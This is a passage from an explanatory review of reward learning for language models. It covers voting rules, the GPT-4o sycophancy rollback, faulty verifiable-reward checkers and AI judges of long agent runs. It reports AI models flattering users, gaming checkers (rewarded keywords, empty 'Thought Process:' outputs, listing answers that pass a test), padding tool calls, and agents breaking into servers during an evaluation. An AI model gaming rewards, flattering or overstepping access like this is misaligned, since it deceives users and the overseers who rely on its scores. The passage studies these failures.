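Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a policy whose answers people would choose over any other policy's at least half the time, rather than fitting scores. In the three-answer example, that policy always gives A. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy gives each of the three answers some of the time.

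Ordinary RLHF has a worse guarantee. Without a KL penalty, its distortion when k is 4.6 is above 2.34 but at most 2.34 squared, or about 5.5. Limiting how far the policy can move from its starting point can make the distortion much larger.

| Answer | Value to 96% of people | Value to 4% of people | Average value | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
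| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve C. B then gets a higher score than A because it wins slightly more often. The starting policy almost never gives C, and the limit prevents training from making C common. That leaves A and B, and the trained policy gives B, which is worth about a fifth as much as A. In such cases, the distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it is unbounded if developers select pairs in certain uneven ways. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem in this model, but Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

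These are worst cases. The example depends on people mostly comparing answers that the starting policy rarely gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the comparisons come from that policy's own answers. They also analyse one prompt at a time, so they don't cover errors in generalising to new prompts. A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result. When A was worth 0.6 on average, B 0.94 and the third answer less, the Borda ranking picked B, and Nash learning would have picked A.

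### Choosing a voting rule openly

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use it when people's feedback conflicts. Part of the case is that every method of fitting preferences implies a rule for making collective decisions, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Developers who don't choose a voting rule deliberately will still be using one, often the Borda count.

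The theory offers tests for comparing rules, such as whether a rule respects unanimous preferences, whether it picks an option that beats every other option, and whether it ignores duplicates. A rule can pass one test and fail another. For example, Nash learning without a KL penalty ignores exact copies of an answer, but near-copies can change its result.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a good result for the group. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality will prefer the first answer. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together, also ranks the first answer higher (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3).

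One comparison per person can't support that kind of judgement, because an even split may mean that nobody cares or that two groups strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. Recording which choices came from the same person could therefore be more useful than collecting many more anonymous choices.

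A developer can also use more than one reward. Some methods learn a reward for each group of people and then show users several answers or let them pick a policy. Others adjust the reward to each user, which avoids outvoting minorities but may reinforce what people already believe. Neither approach settles what to do when one user's preferred answer would harm someone else.

### Choices as evidence of values

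Some critics think preferences are the wrong target, so a fairer voting rule wouldn't satisfy them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Someone may prefer an answer because it is honest, kind or funny. A system that doesn't know which reason applied may extend the preference to new cases in ways the person would reject.

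People's reasons also can't always be converted into a single score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. A learned reward, however, has to score one higher or score both the same. Preferences also change as people learn and reflect, and sometimes as people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, so it is unclear which of a person's preferences an AI system should satisfy.

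Pooling choices adds another problem, because people may be answering a different question from the one that matters. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted stories. Their answers may be good evidence of what they would enjoy, but they don't show that the model should produce the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. When raters judge whether an answer is harmful, developers might give more weight to the people it would affect, who often know more about the harm.

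One proposed alternative is to hold each AI system to standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, would respect the user's values, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and refuse to harm others. The proposal doesn't include a method for reaching agreement when people's values conflict, or a fallback if they can't agree.

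Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think reward learning can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. They also observe that RLHF often works towards standards already. Raters who choose the more helpful or truthful answer are judging how well it meets a criterion, not saying what they want for themselves.

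Probably the best defence of preference learning is that people's choices can be useful evidence of how to apply an agreed standard, even if preferences aren't the ultimate goal. For example, "Respect the user's autonomy" doesn't settle whether a chatbot should challenge a user's plan to leave college, and a programmer would struggle to write a rule that did. People can compare two possible replies much more easily. But they may agree on the standard and still disagree about the replies, so developers would still need a way to combine their judgements.

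*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who may be applying the designers' judgement on their behalf, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising authority over how the system should behave. If they are standing in for the designers, disagreement may be a sign that the instructions need rewriting. If they are providing evidence, it makes sense to give more weight to raters who know more. If they have authority, everyone affected has a claim to be represented, and the choice of voting rule becomes a question of fairness.

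In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) defends RLHF on different grounds, arguing that developers can compare particular behaviours, reduce obvious harms and keep revising the system without first agreeing on a complete theory of justice. This is a good answer to anyone who demands such a theory before work can begin, but it is less convincing as a defence of pooled choices, because a change that most raters see as an improvement may remove the Pell Grant information.

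Later critics have challenged both preferences and negotiated standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 research papers and found that most used preferences as a stand-in for values without defining values. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that matching preferences is the wrong aim, but objects that people with bad values could negotiate standards that endorse those values. It proposes a non-negotiable minimum standard, which someone must have the authority to set.

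*Constructive Alignment* (2026) focuses on how AI systems can change what people want. A satisfied user may have received what they wanted, or may have come to want what the system provides. Asking the user to choose between two answers can't show which happened, and neither can applying a voting rule to millions of such choices.

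## Experience with deployed language models and agents

### InstructGPT

In January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI called this the first use of its alignment research in a product.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method. They started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Training had three stages:

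1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Most of the prompts in the project came from customers.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer.
3. The model from the first stage practised on about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored its answers, and a KL penalty kept it close to its starting point. Nobody labelled these answers.

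Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the second stage produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise choices, ignoring ties. These pairs carry less information than the same number of separate choices. For example, a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs but contains at most 18.5 bits.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original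 training into the third stage.

Many of the people who judged the results had also supplied the training data, but a separate group of contractors who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT about as often. The experiment didn't include a handwritten reward, so it doesn't show that a learned one is better. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict text, and almost any training towards helpful answers might have improved it. The comparison between training stages is more informative. Contractors preferred the final models to models trained only to imitate written answers.

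Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that RLHF and related methods have since become central to how developers steer language models.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. People use deployed assistants for their own purposes, some for months, and can reveal problems that no researcher thought to test for. But the cause of a problem is harder to isolate in deployment than in an experiment.

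On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that made answers more flattering. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

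Adding a useful signal can make the total reward favour flattery, even if nobody decided that flattery is good. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 3 points and a flattering one 2, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 1 and 2.5. If the ratings count for half as much as the primary signal, the frank answer wins by 3.5 to 3.25. If both signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 4.5 to 4.

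OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. None of the tests the company used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. The company later called this the wrong decision.

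The A/B tests had the same weakness as the new reward. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to score well. Ziegler and colleagues had worried about the same problem when they hired one pool of workers both to train their models and to grade them.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even if the numbers looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

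The episode is good evidence that people's approval can mislead a developer at a very large scale, but weaker evidence about which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed one change at a time. A thumbs-up also differs from a pairwise choice because the user may never see another answer. OpenAI didn't say what its primary signal was. If it was a reward learned from people's choices, one kind of human judgement had been limiting the harm done by another. That would fit the finding that preference for agreement varies between datasets and was strongest among Chatbot Arena's users.

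### Written goals return

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document about how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the April update. The rule didn't prevent the update because no launch test measured whether the model followed it. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests.

Developers are returning to written goals, such as the Model Spec, though they rarely write a complete reward function. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, its reward signals are meant to measure several things, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The table shows what people write down and what is left to judgment for each main source of reward.

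| Source of reward | What developers write | What still depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | An answer key or tests, and rules for comparing answers with them | Nothing at the moment of scoring, but the program ignores whatever it doesn't check |
| Rubric | A list of criteria | Whether an answer meets each criterion |
| Published principles | General rules of conduct | What the rules require in a particular case |
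| Choices or thumbs | Instructions to raters, if any | Which answers are good |

Verifiable rewards come closest to writing the goal down. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and say the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. They report that most open reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, now rely on this approach.

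DeepSeek-R1's training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer then gets an advantage of 1.7 and each failing answer gets −0.6, so training makes the passing answers more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. An answer that the program accepts by mistake gets the same advantage as a correct one.

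Rubrics extend this approach to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a program can't check the whole answer. A rubric for medical advice might give one point for asking about allergies and another for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A language model usually decides whether an answer earns each point. The developers write down what matters, but the reward still depends on what the judging model has learned. Gupta and Joshi note that a rubric can fail because its criteria are wrong or because the judge misapplies them.

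Published principles leave more to judgement. A principle such as honesty doesn't settle how bluntly to criticise someone's first novel. OpenAI said in its first account of the GPT-4o episode that it starts from the Model Spec and uses feedback such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply it. So users partly shape how the models apply the principles.

Wang, Tian and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning from AI feedback keeps the mathematics of RLHF but replaces the human raters with a language model. This is cheaper, but the reward misses whatever the judging model misses, and the trained model can learn to produce answers that the judging model scores highly even if people wouldn't prefer them. Human judgement can still affect the reward, because earlier human feedback may have shaped the judging model.

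### When the checking program is wrong

Programs that compute verifiable rewards sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, although many researchers expected these rewards to be hard to exploit. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of these errors. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a key are nearly always right when they accept an answer, but they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct and had often been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Four setups of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key. One checker accepted any whole number that was off by one if the correct answer was at least 10,000.

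Tests for code can accept wrong answers. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software problems, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests. Even a computer-checked proof shows only that the formal statement is true, and that statement may not express the problem someone wanted to solve.

The harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to cause the errors. Suppose errors are random. Write a for the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and b for the share of correct answers that it rejects. The average reward is a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a correct one, so the difference is

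J = 1 − a − b

With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, J is 0.7. Correct answers still earn more on average, and training should move in the right direction at roughly 70% of its normal speed. If J is zero, the reward carries no information, and if J is negative, wrong answers earn more on average.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning, so J doesn't fully predict how errors affect training.

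Reward errors that a model can trigger are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly rewarded the keyword "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. In another case, a language model judge tended to accept answers that opened like careful reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

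The checker can also test the wrong thing without any technical error. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to find a rule that explained a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models listed each train's direction instead of stating a rule. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the directions were right. Helff and colleagues found this shortcut in reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, but not in models without such training, such as GPT-4.5. Researchers have measured similar faults in coding agents.

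Faulty tests don't always damage what a model learns. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a gap in a test suite lets the same wrong program pass every time, whereas many experiments use random errors. Gupta and Joshi review one experiment that trained on such suites, in which the reward rose by an extra 8 points while accuracy on new tasks hardly changed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which making half of the checkers too permissive lowered true performance by 7 points. The results may differ because of how easily the models could find and repeat the accepted mistakes.

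A developer can't rely on the training record alone to find wrong answers that the checker accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two situations. In the first, every accepted answer is correct, and in the second, some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training is identical and leaves the same record. An alarm based only on that record would therefore go off equally often in both.

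The proof allows any definition of correctness, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about human goals. A person who understands the task could often spot a wrong answer by reading it, but they would be using knowledge the checker didn't supply.

Moya and colleagues also built a small example. A language model had to replace a series of digits by following rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had a wrong beginning but a correct ending, so copying it earned the reward. About 30% of the answers in the model's initial training were correct, and another 30% were wrong but passed the check. After the model trained further on the checker's reward, 99.4% of its answers to new prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

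They then revealed whether some of the accepted answers were correct and used this to steer training away from the known mistakes. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to reach 95% correct, and checking all of them gave 97%. A program checked the answers, so these figures don't include the effect of human error. In less artificial tasks, people might have to judge whether an answer is right, rather than which of two answers is better.

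Answers from stronger models can also be harder to check. Gupta and Joshi report that one checking model without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. As a reward, the checking model was therefore less accurate for the stronger model, which supports the claim that goals become harder to specify as AI systems improve.

### Judging an agent's work over hundreds of steps

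Raters in the study by Christiano and colleagues took a few seconds to compare two short clips. But an agent that uses a computer may click, type and scroll hundreds of times during a task, and one wrong action in the middle can spoil the result. Three benchmarks from 2026 tested whether AI judges can assess a run, meaning everything the agent did during one task.

| | Plan-RewardBench | AgentHorizon | OSWorld-Pro |
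|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Which of two runs is better | Whether a run did what the instruction asked | What each step contributes to a series of subgoals |
| Length of a run | Median of 9 turns | Median of 121 steps | Up to hundreds of steps |
| Best AI judge | 70% correct on average | 81% correct on the hard tasks | 94% of subgoal outcomes correct |
| Particular weakness | Very long runs | Unwanted side effects | Recognising impossible subgoals |

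Only the first benchmark uses pairwise choices. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built it from 1,171 pairs of runs in which agents used software tools. A panel of language models chose the better run in each pair. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other, although least often on complex plans (Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

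The best AI judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Several judges fell below 50% when the text exceeded 32,000 tokens. The judges often missed that the user had changed the request, and preferred a run that completed the original plan. They gave credit for repeating a failed action unchanged. They also tended to prefer agents that used unnecessary tools over agents that answered directly.

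These pairs were deliberately difficult, and many of the worse runs contained only a small mistake. The judges might do better on typical pairs. But an agent that is already fairly good will also produce pairs with small differences, and Bakshi and Bose's planner failed because its learned reward didn't reflect such differences.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used much longer runs, recorded by people working on ordinary computers. They wrote pairs of similar instructions and carried out both. Swapping the instructions within a pair then produced runs that looked competent but didn't do what was asked. In one 115-step example, the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon near the beginning. The rest went smoothly, so a judge who looked only for a finished logo would accept the run.

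On the hard tasks, GPT-5.5 accepted 72% of the good runs and rejected 90% of the bad ones. It did better when it could search the screenshots with tools than when it received them all at once (81% versus 69% on average). Another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, did worse with tools.

Side effects were the hardest mistakes to identify. In these runs, the person completed the task but also did something harmful or unwanted, such as posting an update to a channel for all staff. GPT-5.5, the best judge of these mistakes, rejected the run and named the right kind of mistake in only 24% of 232 cases. It may have rejected some of the remaining 76% for the wrong reason.

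People also had trouble judging some of these runs. Lù and colleagues started with 850 recordings that were supposed to be successful and discarded 327 because reviewers couldn't resolve doubts about them. They didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed, so the benchmark can't show how well people would do on the same test.

The third benchmark does include such a measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, divided each of 305 tasks into subgoals that an agent had to complete in order. For every step, a trained worker recorded which subgoal it was for, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress toward it, and whether the step completed it. A reviewer labelled the same run before seeing the worker's answers. Their labels agreed closely on all four questions, with kappas from 0.85 to 0.99.

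The best AI judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, was nearly as good as the human reviewers at deciding which subgoals an agent had completed (94.1% against 95.6%). It was much worse at recognising whether a subgoal was possible, scoring 62 out of 100 against 92 for people on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. It was also worse at judging whether a step made progress (75 against 94). People labelled subgoals impossible three times as often as the model did (15.3% against 5.1%). Such errors could matter in training, because an agent should stop and report an impossible request instead of looking for a way round it.

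Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that judges should look at how an agent works as well as what it produces. They mention a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during an evaluation. A reward based only on the final answer would not have penalised the break-in.

People can therefore assess long runs reliably if someone divides the work into clear parts, but this takes a lot of time. Workers on OSWorld-Pro spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. At that rate, comparing two runs would take at least 10 hours, and the 5,500 choices that Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game would take at least 55,000 hours. That estimate is probably far too high, because a simple choice shouldn't require a label for every step. Reviewers took about 15 minutes to check each of AgentHorizon's mismatched runs, which would reduce the total to about 2,750 hours. However,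 a choice wouldn't show which of several hundred steps had caused the problem.

Judging each subgoal separately gives the learning program more information, but someone has to write the subgoals first. For OSWorld-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted them, and people checked and corrected them. Part of the goal is then written down again, as in a rubric, instead of learned from people's choices.

None of the benchmarks trained an agent on the judgements, so they don't show what an agent would learn from a judge's mistakes. GPT-5.6-Sol judged the runs in OSWorld-Pro for about 82 cents each, so developers have a strong reason to replace people with AI judges. But an agent trained to score well with such a judge may learn to exploit its biases. Wang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a judge treats more tool use as a sign of better work, an agent can raise its reward by calling tools it doesn't need.
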